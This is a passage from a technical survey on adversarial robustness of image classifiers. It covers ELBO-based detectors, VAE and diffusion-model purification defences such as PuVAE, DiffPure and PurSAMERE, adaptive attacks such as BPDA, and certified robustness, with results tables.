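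In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked AEROBLADE and two later detectors by raising the reconstruction error of generated images. A perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255 generally reduced the AUROC to 0.5 or less, and attacks prepared on one autoencoder also worked on others. These results are weaker evidence about ELBO detectors, because raising the error is easier than lowering it, and even random noise tends to raise it.

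One of the later detectors has an optional second score, based on how well a diffusion model reconstructs the latent code. Detection of fakes with this score improved as the perturbation grew. But the attack had not targeted the score, so here too only a joint attack would be a fair test.

### What a convincing evaluation includes

An evaluation of an ELBO detector needs to state how the defender computes the score, including the decoder variance, the number of latent codes per image and every threshold. Its main result should be the share of all images that an attacker can get both misclassified and accepted, at a fixed false positive rate and over a range of perturbation budgets. Carlini and Wagner recommend giving at least the detection rate at 1% false positives. Robust accuracy can't be calculated from AUROC alone, so Tramèr could not check detectors whose papers reported only AUROC.

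The adaptive attacks should target the whole ELBO, each of its terms separately, and the classifier and detector together. They should average over the random latent codes, and some should work without gradients. The weight on the detection penalty also matters a great deal, as it did in Li and colleagues' test on MNIST. *USAD* (2026), a recent statistical detector, was tested against an attack with full access to both classifier and detector, but the attack's formula fixes the penalty's weight at 1. *A Few Large Shifts* tests a range of weights, which is safer.

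Testing a detector on many standard attacks doesn't show whether it can withstand an attacker who knows what it measures. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on one attack and tests it on four others, which helps show that the detector hasn't just memorised one pattern. But those four attacks don't try to evade detection, so the paper's separate detector-aware test is also necessary.

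Including an adaptive attack doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues report that such attacks were almost unheard of in evaluations of defences in 2017 and nearly universal by 2020. They still broke all thirteen defences they examined, most of which had already been tested with an adaptive attack. A useful check is to raise the perturbation budget until the attacker could replace the image with a clean one from another class. The attack should then succeed almost every time the classifier labels that other image correctly and the detector accepts it. If it doesn't, the attack is broken, and its results at smaller budgets are weak evidence of robustness.

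The data should include photographs as well as MNIST digits. The clean images should include JPEGs of varying quality, resized pictures and noisy ones, and the defender should report a false positive rate for each kind. The defender should also release the code, because Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied when the designers had not released theirs.

The evaluation should compare the detector's robust accuracy with that of the best current classifier at half the perturbation budget. If the detector's accuracy is much higher, the more likely reason is that the attack was weak, because a real gap that large would imply a breakthrough in robust classification.

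## Purification by raising a VAE's ELBO

The simplest way to purify an image with a VAE is to run it through the model once and classify the reconstruction, as MagNet's reformer did with ordinary autoencoders. A slower method starts from the input and adjusts its pixels to raise the ELBO, which preserves much more of the original image.

### One pass through a VAE

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, gave the encoder and the decoder a class label as an extra input. To purify an image, PuVAE tries every label:

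1. For each label, the encoder proposes a Gaussian over 32 latent coordinates. PuVAE draws a code from it, with the noise reduced to a tenth of its usual size.
2. The decoder turns the code and the label into a picture.
3. PuVAE keeps the picture closest to the input and passes it to the classifier.

The training loss weighted the KL term ten times as heavily as the reconstruction loss. It also included a classification loss, which penalised reconstructions that a separate classifier mislabelled. With the heavy KL weight, the decoder produced a typical member of whichever class it was given. When Hwang and colleagues weighted reconstruction more heavily than the KL term, codes were in unlikely regions and the decoder produced strange images. They chose the heavy KL weight because it gave the highest accuracy under attack.

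A typical 7 omits both the attacker's noise and the slant and thickness of the original stroke. This does little harm on MNIST, where the label doesn't depend on such details. Photographs are harder to purify, because no typical image of a dog can represent all the breeds, poses and backgrounds.

On MNIST, attacks cut the accuracy of two classifiers to between 0% and 29%, and PuVAE raised it to between 81% and 93%. With PuVAE, accuracy under attack was 45% to 81% on Fashion-MNIST and only 32% to 36% on CIFAR-10, where the unprotected classifiers correctly classified 80% and 82% of clean photographs.

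On CIFAR-10, accuracy after purification hardly depends on the attack. For one classifier, it was 33.7% for the single-step attack with a budget of 0.06, or about 15/255, and 36.4% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. If leftover perturbation were the main problem, accuracy should have been much higher for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The reconstruction itself probably destroys most of the information the classifier needs.

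All of these attacks targeted the classifier alone. PuVAE's decoder generates a picture of whatever class it is given, so choosing the picture closest to the input image nearly amounts to choosing the label. An attacker who knows about PuVAE therefore has to move the image closer to a wrong class's picture than to the right one's. Hwang and colleagues did not test such an attack.

PuVAE's clearest advantage is speed. It purified 128 MNIST images in 0.11 seconds, compared with 14.8 seconds for Defense-GAN, which uses gradient descent to search for a generated image that matches the input.

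### Correcting the image instead of replacing it

Yang and colleagues, who proved the lemma on reconstruction error described earlier, add a small correction to the attacked image and classify the corrected image rather than a reconstruction. They use the decoder only to compute the correction.

*Training.* The model is the joint one described earlier, a VAE with a linear classifier on its latent code. Training maximises

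ELBO + 8 · E( log p(y|z) )

where y is the correct label and the average is over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. The aim is for the classifier and the decoder to agree on what each code means.

Like the lemma, Theorem 1 assumes that people's labels don't change within distance τ of the clean image x, that x has a reconstruction error of at most κ, and that the classifier labels each code as a person would label the decoded picture. Suppose an attacker adds δ to x and the defender adds a correction c, each of size at most (τ − κ)/2. If the corrected image x″ = x + δ + c has a reconstruction error of at most κ, the classifier labels it correctly.

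The proof is again the triangle inequality. Let x̂ be the reconstruction of x″. Then

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + ‖c‖ + ‖x̂ − x″‖ ≤ (τ − κ)/2 + (τ − κ)/2 + κ = τ

A person would therefore give x̂ the same label as x, and the classifier has to agree with that person.

With τ = 0.3 and κ = 0.1, the attack and the correction can each be as large as 0.1. A suitable correction always exists, because c = −δ restores the clean image, but any correction that meets the conditions gives the right label. With perfect reconstruction, the theorem covers attacks up to τ/2. The limit is half of τ because the correction may move the image as far as the attack did, possibly in the same direction. Tramèr's theorem on detectors has the same halving for the same reason.

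The theorem does not depend on what the attacker knows, so it would also hold against adaptive attacks. However, real systems do not fully meet its conditions, because a trained classifier and decoder are not consistent on every code and the search for a correction can fail.

The theorem also doesn't involve the KL term. To justify including it, Yang and colleagues also assume that the classifier and decoder are more likely to agree on codes that are probable given the image. They therefore raise the whole ELBO instead of only lowering the reconstruction error.

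*The algorithm.* For colour images, the purifier works as follows:

1. Start with a random correction, drawing each pixel's value uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the ELBO with respect to the correction.
3. Move each pixel's correction by 1/255 or 2/255 in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip the correction to the range from −8/255 to 8/255, and the corrected image to valid pixel values.
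5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 32 updates.
6. Do all this from 16 random starts, keep the image with the highest ELBO and classify its latent code.

Steps 1 to 5 would be an ordinary PGD attack if they used the classifier's loss instead of the ELBO. The attacker and the purifier can each change a pixel by up to 8/255, so a pixel in the purified image can differ from its clean value by up to 16/255.

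### Which part does the work

Yang and colleagues compared this purifier with two simpler ones that lower only the reconstruction error at test time. The first uses the same VAE, and the second uses a plain autoencoder with a classifier on its code, trained without sampling noise or a KL term. The table gives accuracy under BPDA, the strongest adaptive attack they tried, which the next part explains. The attack budget was 50/255 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

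| Data set | Plain autoencoder, reconstruction error | VAE, reconstruction error | VAE, full ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77.41% | 68.03% | 83.08% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.65% | 49.82% | 60.24% |
| SVHN | 7.65% | 66.68% | 64.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.70% | 43.02% | 47.43% |

Training the model as a VAE adds 42 points on CIFAR-10 and 59 on SVHN. Including the KL term at test time adds another 4 points on CIFAR-10 but lowers the result by 2 on SVHN. The KL term therefore seems to matter more for shaping the latent space during training than for optimisation at test time.

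MNIST is the exception. When both models lowered only the reconstruction error, the plain autoencoder did better than the VAE under BPDA and, at the same budget, under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks (91% against 54% under AutoAttack). But when AutoAttack had a Euclidean budget of 3 instead, the plain autoencoder fell to 21%, while the VAE scored 67%.

The comparison also shows that joint training alone is not enough. The plain autoencoder's classifier and decoder share an encoder too, yet purification barely protected the classifier on three of the four data sets. This is probably because, without noise, the classifier can rely on tiny differences between codes that don't affect the decoder's output. The VAE's sampling noise blurs those differences during training, so the classifier and decoder have to use the same coarse features.

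Yang and colleagues also measured the two ELBO terms separately and found that standard attacks on the VAE's classifier raised both the reconstruction error and the KL term. This is one of the few direct measurements of the KL term under attack. Its rise is easier to explain here than it would be for a separately trained classifier, because the attack has to change the latent code to succeed.

Purification appears to move the code most of the way back to where it was before the attack. On CelebA, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the mean squared error between the reconstructions of attacked and clean images was 417 before purification and 34 after. The typical pixel difference therefore fell from about 20 intensity levels to about 6.

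Purification lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 91.82% to 77.97%. The purifier treats every input as if it were attacked, and almost any clean photograph has a neighbour with a higher ELBO. Nalisnick and colleagues' results showed that this neighbour may just be smoother or greyer.

Yang and colleagues suggest purifying only the inputs that a detector flags. This would leave most clean images unaltered, but any attack the detector missed would reach a classifier whose accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.05%.

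With a larger encoder, ResNet-50, clean accuracy fell less, from 94.82% to 85.12%, and accuracy under BPDA was 57.15%. Purification added little to a network already trained on adversarial examples, which scored 58.65% under AutoAttack without purification and 60.52% under BPDA with it.

The number of classes seems to affect purification more than image size does. For gender classification on 128-by-128-pixel CelebA faces, purification lowered clean accuracy by one point, and accuracy under BPDA was 74.02%. On CIFAR-100, purification lowered clean accuracy from 72.37% to 42.96%, and accuracy under BPDA was only 16.87%. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker CIFAR-100 results to the training data, which has 500 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

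Purification is also slow. Running 32 steps with ResNet-50 took 17.65 seconds for a batch of 256 images, and Yang and colleagues report that the whole process takes roughly 100 times as much computation as ordinary classification. One start should need about that much, because each step computes a gradient, which takes about as long as three forward passes. Sixteen starts need 16 times as much computation, even if they run in parallel.

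### Is BPDA strong enough?

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker use gradients against a purifier that is hard to differentiate. The technique comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%.

Let F(x) be the purified image and L the classifier's loss. By the chain rule, the gradient of L(F(x)) with respect to the input is

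Jᵀ ∇L, with ∇L computed at F(x)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the purifier's output with respect to its input. BPDA runs the real purifier but replaces J with something simpler, usually the identity matrix. In practice, the attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the unpurified image.

This works well if the purifier passes on small changes almost unaltered. Otherwise the estimated gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose that raising pixel A by one step makes the purifier lower pixel B by half a step, and that the loss rises by 1 for each step in A and by 3 for each step in B. Raising A then changes the loss by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, but BPDA ignores the effect on B and so raises A.

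Computing J exactly would not help an attacker against Yang and colleagues' purifier. Each purification step uses only the signs of the gradient, and a tiny change to the input flips none of them. The correction stays the same, so the purified image changes exactly as the input does, and J is the identity except at pixels clipped to black or white. But an attack step of 2/255 can flip many signs, and the attacker needs to predict how the purifier will then respond. One way is to replace the sign with a smooth function when computing gradients, differentiate through all 32 purification steps, and average over the random starts. Yang and colleagues do not report such an attack.

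Their other adaptive attack maximised a weighted sum of the classification loss and the ELBO, to find a misclassified image that the purifier would barely change. It was weaker than BPDA, and accuracy rose as they put more weight on the ELBO. Its perturbations seemed more related to the image's content. However, the attack doesn't run the purifier, so it can't account for how purification would change the image.

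There is good reason to doubt robustness results obtained with identity BPDA. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues warn that the identity approximation can be weaker when purification takes many steps. They re-tested nine defences that adjust the input or the model for each image, and found that all nine original papers had overestimated the robustness of their defences. Four of the defences made an already robust classifier weaker. One of these, AID-purifier, changes the input until a detector no longer classifies it as attacked. It lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier from 49.3% to 43.8%.

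The most relevant case for BPDA is a purifier by Yoon and colleagues (2021), which follows a learned gradient of the data's log-density. They reported 69.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD with identity BPDA, averaged over the purifier's random noise. Croce and colleagues didn't need the approximation, because the whole purifier was differentiable. They computed the real gradients, averaged them over 200 runs of the purifier at each step, and reduced accuracy to 33.7% in only ten attack steps. Some of the drop may be due to the heavier averaging, but the purifier was much weaker against this attack than its results under identity BPDA had suggested.

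Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) introduced SOAP, the defence most like Yang and colleagues', in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*. They train a classifier together with a second task that needs no labels, expecting attacks that disturb classification to disturb the second task too. At test time, SOAP takes signed gradient steps on the pixels to lower the second task's loss. For MNIST, that task is to reconstruct the image from a noisy copy. In another version, label consistency, the classifier should give similar scores to two altered copies of the same image.

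A defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, so SOAP tries a range of correction sizes and uses the smallest one that minimises the loss. Yang and colleagues instead set the correction budget to 8/255 in their main tests, the same as the attack's, although they report that other values also work.

Shi and colleagues reported that SOAP withstood an attack on both tasks at once. Croce and colleagues then attacked the label-consistency version on CIFAR-10. They averaged the classifier's gradient over the intermediate images, rather than computing it only at the final purified image, to push the whole path towards a wrong label. After 1,000 attack steps, accuracy was 3.7%, down from the 51.02% in the original paper. SOAP also made classification 518 times slower.

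An ELBO purifier might not fail in the same way, because label consistency is a different objective and may be easier to satisfy with a wrong label. But the same attack would be easy to run on Yang and colleagues' purifier, since it requires only the classifier's gradient at each of the 32 intermediate images. Their own BPDA attack took 50 steps and used just the final image.

The 47.43% on CIFAR-10 is therefore an upper bound, and the true figure may be well below it. Even 47.43% is lower than the 70.69% that Yang and colleagues quote for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison, and that network classifies an image in a single pass.

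### Other ways to search

*Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of purification to patch attacks, which alter a small region of an image. It reports significantly better accuracy on CelebA and Fashion-MNIST. Patch attacks are a demanding test because they can change a few pixels by far more than 8/255.

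A purifier may also be useful when it undoes only part of an attack. *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update* (2023) purifies images step by step with a VAE trained on clean data, then looks at how the classifier's scores change. Suppose an attacked cat image scores 2 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", and after purification the scores are 5 and 7. The classifier still picks "dog", but the score for "cat" has risen, which suggests that the attack had pushed it down. The paper includes a proof that some step size always gives the right label after a single update, but a defender who doesn't know the label can't directly check which step size that is.

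*Sampling new codes.* When the attack has fooled the encoder, the defender can repair the latent code and leave the pixels alone. This is the approach of Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), whose measurements of attacked codes came up earlier. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draws samples from a distribution by taking many small random steps. The target here is the distribution of codes given the attacked image x′, whose log-density is, up to a constant,

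log p(x′|z) + log p(z)

In the simplest version, the sampler starts at the encoder's code and proposes a small random move. It accepts any move that raises this sum. If a move lowers the sum by d nats, the sampler accepts it with probability e⁻ᵈ, which is about 5% when d is 3.

In the kitten example, the sampler should move from the planted code towards codes that decode to a kitten. Likelihood regret uses the size of the same improvement as its score, but a repair method keeps the new code.

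The sampler can still get stuck. If every path to the kitten codes passes through a region 100 nats below the starting point, small steps will almost never cross it.

A repaired latent code also doesn't help a separate classifier that takes pixels as input. The defender would have to decode the code first, and the resulting image would lose detail, as it does with PuVAE.

*Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) replaces the VAE with a consistency model, which can turn Gaussian noise into an image in one step. Its purifier, CMAP, starts from random noise vectors and adjusts them until the generated image matches the input in brightness, colour and structure. It then classifies the generated image.

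The paper argues that gradient-based attacks can't easily target CMAP, because the search starts from noise and the perturbation doesn't feed directly into it. But the search optimizes for a match to the attacked image, so the perturbation still affects its result. Song and colleagues made a similar argument for PixelDefend, which a gradient-free attack later broke.

### Minimising the expected reconstruction error

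*PurSAMERE* is a 2026 purifier that looks for a nearby image with a low expected reconstruction error. It has no encoder or latent code. Instead it uses a denoiser D, a network trained to recover clean images from noisy ones, and measures

R(x) = E‖x − D(x + σu)‖² / σ²

where u is standard Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. If adding noise to x and then removing it tends to return x, the error is low.

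The linear autoencoder in the earlier example has zero reconstruction error everywhere on its subspace, so its error can't distinguish likely images on that surface from unlikely ones. The expected error can. For small σ, it is approximately

R(x) ≈ n + σ² ( ‖∇ log p(x)‖² + 2 Δ log p(x) )

where n is the number of pixel values, p is the density of the data and Δ adds up the second derivatives.

In one dimension, suppose the second derivative of the log-density is −1 at a peak and +1 at a trough. The gradient is zero at both, so a purifier that only searches for a zero gradient could stop at either. The error is about 1 − 2σ² at the peak and 1 + 2σ² at the trough, so minimising it favours peaks.

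The search takes 232 steps, with the noise getting weaker at each one. A learned denoiser's mistakes can create narrow false minima. To avoid these, each step first moves the image a distance of 1.5 in the direction that raises the error fastest, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original image. This favours broad minima, where the error stays low nearby. Each step computes two gradients with four noise draws each, so purifying one image takes 232 × 2 × 4 = 1,856 forward and backward passes through the denoiser.

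The classifier was trained on clean images and their purified versions, so it had already seen the kind of image the purifier produces. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, accuracy depended on how far the purifier could move an image in Euclidean distance:

| Purification radius | Clean | Standard attack | BPDA, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
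| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

The purifier uses the same noise draws every time, and the attacker knows them. This avoids a common flaw in such tests, where a defence looks strong only because its gradients are noisy.

However, every adaptive test of PurSAMERE used the identity approximation. *PurSAMERE* addresses this concern by running more attack steps and reports 67.9% accuracy on 1,000 images after 200 steps, but extra steps can't correct a gradient that consistently points in the wrong direction.

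The approximation is also harder to justify here than for Yang and colleagues' purifier. PurSAMERE's optimiser uses the sizes of successive gradients as well as their signs, so J is generally not the identity. Differentiating through 232 steps would take a lot of memory, but an attacker could shorten the search while preparing the attack, or average gradients along the path as Croce and colleagues did. The 69% is promising but unproven until someone tries such an attack.

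### Removing the wrong label without restoring the right one

A purifier can also defeat the attacker's aim and still give a wrong answer, as an experiment with backdoor attacks shows. In a backdoor attack, someone who controls a model's training teaches it to assign any image containing a trigger, such as a small patch, to a chosen class. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared defences against seven such attacks on an image encoder trained without labels.

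Without a defence, the attacks produced the chosen class 99.18% of the time. An existing defence called DeDe reduced this to 33.82%, but only 0.36% of the triggered images then got the right label, and accuracy on clean images was about 30%. The attack success rate alone would not have shown this failure, so tests of purifiers need to report accuracy as well.

Chen and colleagues' own method restored the right label for 66.49% of triggered images and cut the attack success rate to 3.43%. It also uses a denoiser, but applies it to the compromised encoder's output and guides it with the outputs of two encoders the defender trusts. Those outputs carry information about the true class that the compromised encoder has lost.

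On adversarial examples that were not aimed at the defence, average accuracy was 63.68%. The protection depends on the trusted encoders. In a separate test with four of these encoders, accuracy on triggered images was 62.5% when all four were clean and 0% when the attacker had compromised them all.

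## The diffusion model's ELBO

A VAE's encoder is a trained network, so an attacker can alter an image of a kitten to make the encoder give it the code of another image. Diffusion models also have an ELBO, but their encoder only adds random noise and has no trained weights to exploit. However, their ELBO takes far more computation to estimate, and the estimate varies from one run to the next.

### Adding noise and removing it

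A diffusion model works with a ladder of noise levels, often 1,000 of them. At level t, it adds Gaussian noise to the image x:

x_t = x + σ_t u

Here u is standard Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel value, and σ_t grows with t. The noise is invisible at the lowest level and hides the picture at the highest. Many models also scale down the image's pixel values as they add noise, which changes the formulas but not the idea. A network û learns to predict u from the noisy image and its noise level. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each level, from the highest to the lowest.

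The ELBO treats all the noisy versions of an image together as its latent code. The KL term almost vanishes, because it compares the image at the highest level with a prior of pure noise, and up there a kitten and a truck look the same. What remains is essentially one term per level. Each is a KL divergence between two Gaussians for the next cleaner image. One uses the true clean image and the other uses the network's prediction. If both have variance v, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2v, and the means differ only because of the error in the predicted noise. The sum over all levels is

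ELBO = − Σ w_t E‖û(x_t, t) − u‖² + constant

where the weights w_t follow from the noise levels. Developers often set every weight to 1 because this gives better pictures, but the sum is then no longer exactly the ELBO.

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, σ_t is 0.2 and the noise is 1.5, so the noisy pixel is 0.8. If the network predicts noise of 1.0, its estimate of the clean pixel is 0.8 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6. The squared error in the noise, 0.25, equals the squared error in the pixel, 0.01, divided by σ_t². The diffusion ELBO is therefore a weighted sum of the errors in reconstructing the image from increasingly noisy copies.

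An attacker can still target the denoising network, and a loose bound can still give a likely image a low score. Each noise level also requires its own pass through the network, and comparing ten labels multiplies the computation by ten.

### Classifying with it

As with VAEs, the defender computes the ELBO once for each label, with the label as an extra input to the network, and picks the label with the highest ELBO. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) does this with models that take text descriptions. *A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models* (2024) gives a theoretical justification for using the bound in place of the likelihood.

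Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned the idea into a defence, which purifies the image before comparing labels:

1. Draw one noise level and one sample of noise, and compute the gradient of the denoising error with respect to the pixels, without using any label.
2. Move the image in the direction that lowers the error, which raises the ELBO, and clip it to within 8/255 of the input.
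3. Repeat until there have been five updates.
4. Compute the denoising error of the result for every label, over all the noise levels, and choose the label with the lowest error.

To save time in step 4, they trained a network that predicts the noise for all ten labels in one pass. Training it in the usual way gave only 60% accuracy, because its predictions for different labels were nearly identical. It worked once they trained it to copy the predictions of an ordinary diffusion model.

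They tested the defence on 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, using BPDA to get gradients through the purification steps:

| Defence | Clean | Budget 8/255 | Euclidean length 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 0.01 |
| Comparing labels only | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 9.76 |
| Purifying, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 0.10 |
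| Purifying, then comparing labels | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 1.43 |

The clean accuracy is much higher than that of ABS and the basic version of Glow, which classified little more than half of CIFAR-10 correctly. But comparing labels is not enough on its own, since attacks with a budget of 8/255 cut accuracy to 36%.

With only 512 images, each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the lead over adversarial training is only suggestive. The defence also led on smaller samples from other datasets. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, it reached 53.12%, against 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network. On 256 ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, with a budget of 4/255, the lead was 58.40% to 56.64%.

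Averaging over noise seems to matter more for robustness than an accurate likelihood does. Chen and colleagues also tested SBGC, an older classifier that uses a closely related model and computes each label's likelihood by integration. It classified 95.04% of the clean images correctly but none of the attacked ones. The two systems differ in other ways, but the ELBO's noise should make it harder for a small, precise perturbation to change the score.

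Chen and colleagues also tried averaging over all the noise levels at every purification update, which follows the ELBO's gradient much more accurately. With an ordinary classifier, this reduced robust accuracy from 71.68% to 2.34%. They attribute the original method's higher accuracy to its randomness, which they think smooths the classifier's decisions. But randomness also makes attacks harder to optimise, so the 71.68% may be too high. When the diffusion model chose the label, purification with averaging still reached 73.24%. This fits the lemma about VAEs, where purification depends on a link between the classifier and the generative model.

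Chen and colleagues also derive the best possible diffusion model for a finite set of images, and report that a classifier built on it has 100% robust accuracy. This result is weak evidence about real systems, because the set includes the test images. The model has in effect memorised the clean version of every attacked image, and only has to find the nearest match.

Chen and colleagues checked whether BPDA was a strong enough attack by comparing it with exact gradients, which they had enough memory to compute for one purification update but not for five. With one update, accuracy was 69.53% under exact gradients and 69.92% under BPDA, which is good evidence that BPDA is adequate in that case. The purifier moves each pixel by at most 8/255, so BPDA's identity approximation is more plausible here than for purifiers that redraw the image.

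Their other adaptive attacks are less informative. One searched for misclassified images with a low denoising error and left accuracy at 77.54%, so it was weaker than BPDA. Another matched the class scores of a clean image from a different class, the method that had broken deep Bayes. Accuracy under this attack was 90.04%, slightly higher than on clean images. The attack probably failed to optimise its objective, so the result doesn't show whether a better attack exists.

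### Certificates

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, addressed these doubts by proving that small perturbations can't change the predicted label. The denoising network only receives images covered in Gaussian noise. Shifting the image slightly barely changes the distribution of those noisy copies, so the network's average output can't change quickly, however erratic the network is. This limits how fast the class probabilities can change with the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The label therefore can't change unless the perturbation is long enough to close the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes.

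The limit assumes the worst rate of change along the whole path, so the guarantee is weak. The guaranteed radius can never exceed 0.39, and it averaged 0.156.

A stronger guarantee comes from randomised smoothing, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. If the winning class would get at least a share p of the votes and every other class at most a share q, no perturbation shorter than

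R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can change the winner. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a Gaussian. With σ = 0.25, p = 99% and q = 1%, the radius is 0.58. The defender has to estimate p and q from a sample of votes, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

Smoothing requires a classifier that works on noisy images. A diffusion model can serve as one, because the ELBO of a noisy image is a similar sum that starts at the image's noise level. The most successful version first denoises the image once without a label. It then adds more noise, denoises again for each label, and chooses the label whose results are closest to the first result.

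Of 512 CIFAR-10 images, 82.2% were both classified correctly and certified at a radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5, 54.5% at 0.75 and 38.2% at 1.0. These radii are too small to cover the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel, which allows a change with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. A radius of 1.0 covers changes of up to about 4.6/255 per pixel. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the certified share was 46.3% at 0.25 and 32.8% at 1.0.

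Chen and colleagues put the computation at 100 million to a billion network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image, although their settings (10,000 noisy copies, ten classes and up to 1,000 noise levels) multiply to at most 100 million. They found that diffusion classifiers need fewer evaluations if they use the same noise for every label. Most of the variation in the denoising error comes from the draw of noise, and it largely cancels when all the labels share that draw. As few as eight noise levels were then enough to maintain clean accuracy.

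### DiffPure

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion defence, which purifies inputs without computing an ELBO. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the input, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. For CIFAR-10, the noise level is typically 100 out of 1,000. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times the size of an 8/255 perturbation.

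Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never increases the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images, so enough noise removes the effect of any attack, but it also erases the image. Their bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one grows with the noise level, so the defender has to balance removing the attack against preserving the image.

DiffPure at first looked better than adversarial training, with 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a perturbation budget of 8/255. Nie and colleagues criticised earlier purifiers for avoiding adaptive attacks and made an honest attempt at one, but the gradient it used was wrong.

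An attacker of DiffPure has to backpropagate through about 100 uses of the denoising network. The standard method stores the intermediate results of every use, so memory grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. This method needs little memory, but numerical errors in the solution can make the gradient inaccurate.

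Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a shortcut instead. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the attacker can store a chain that short. Its gradient is not exact, but it is good enough to prepare an attack on the full purifier. Chen and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, computed the exact gradient by storing only some of the intermediate results and recalculating the rest, which trades memory for time. These are the results for DiffPure with a budget of 8/255:

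| Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA (Lee and Kim) | Identity approximation | 81.45% |
| PGD (Lee and Kim) | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack (Lee and Kim) | Shorter chain | 63.60% |
| PGD (Lee and Kim) | Shorter chain | 46.84% |
| PGD (Chen and colleagues) | Exact | 44.53% |

*DiffAttack* (2023) reported almost the same result with its own attack, which reduced robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%, and from 71.29% to 45.31% with a larger classifier. The robust accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack.

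BPDA was the weakest attack in the table, though many papers had treated it as the strongest available. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA is weak here because it approximates the purifier with the identity function. This approximation is reasonable for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change an image, but not for diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes even to clean images.

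DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the same input can give visibly different outputs. A perturbation has to work for most draws, and the gradient from one draw may be useless for the next. Lee and Kim averaged the gradient over 20 draws at each of 200 attack steps. AutoAttack did worse than plain PGD with this averaging, probably because it was designed for deterministic classifiers.

*Keep It Real* (2025) shows that a failed attack can be misleading. Its first attack on a diffusion purifier left accuracy at 69%, above the accuracy without an attack, and was about as harmful as random noise. A later attack succeeded on a weaker version with nine steps, but processed only 16 images a day on an A100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, one chip would need 32 days for the usual 512 images. Few defenders will use that much computing time to break their own work, and an attack that uses less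 makes the defence look better.

Chen and colleagues found that attacks get past purification because part of the perturbation remains and the ordinary classifier is still vulnerable to it, not because the diffusion model produces a picture of another class. When they replaced that classifier with their diffusion classifier, accuracy rose from 53.52% to 69.92% in the same test. *Shared Vulnerabilities* likewise concludes that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly smooths the perturbation.

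Later variants were often evaluated with the same weak test. In *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) steer the denoising away from the classifier's decision boundaries and report 73.05% under AutoAttack. They computed the gradients with the adjoint method, so this figure is comparable to DiffPure's original 70.64%, not its later 46.84%.

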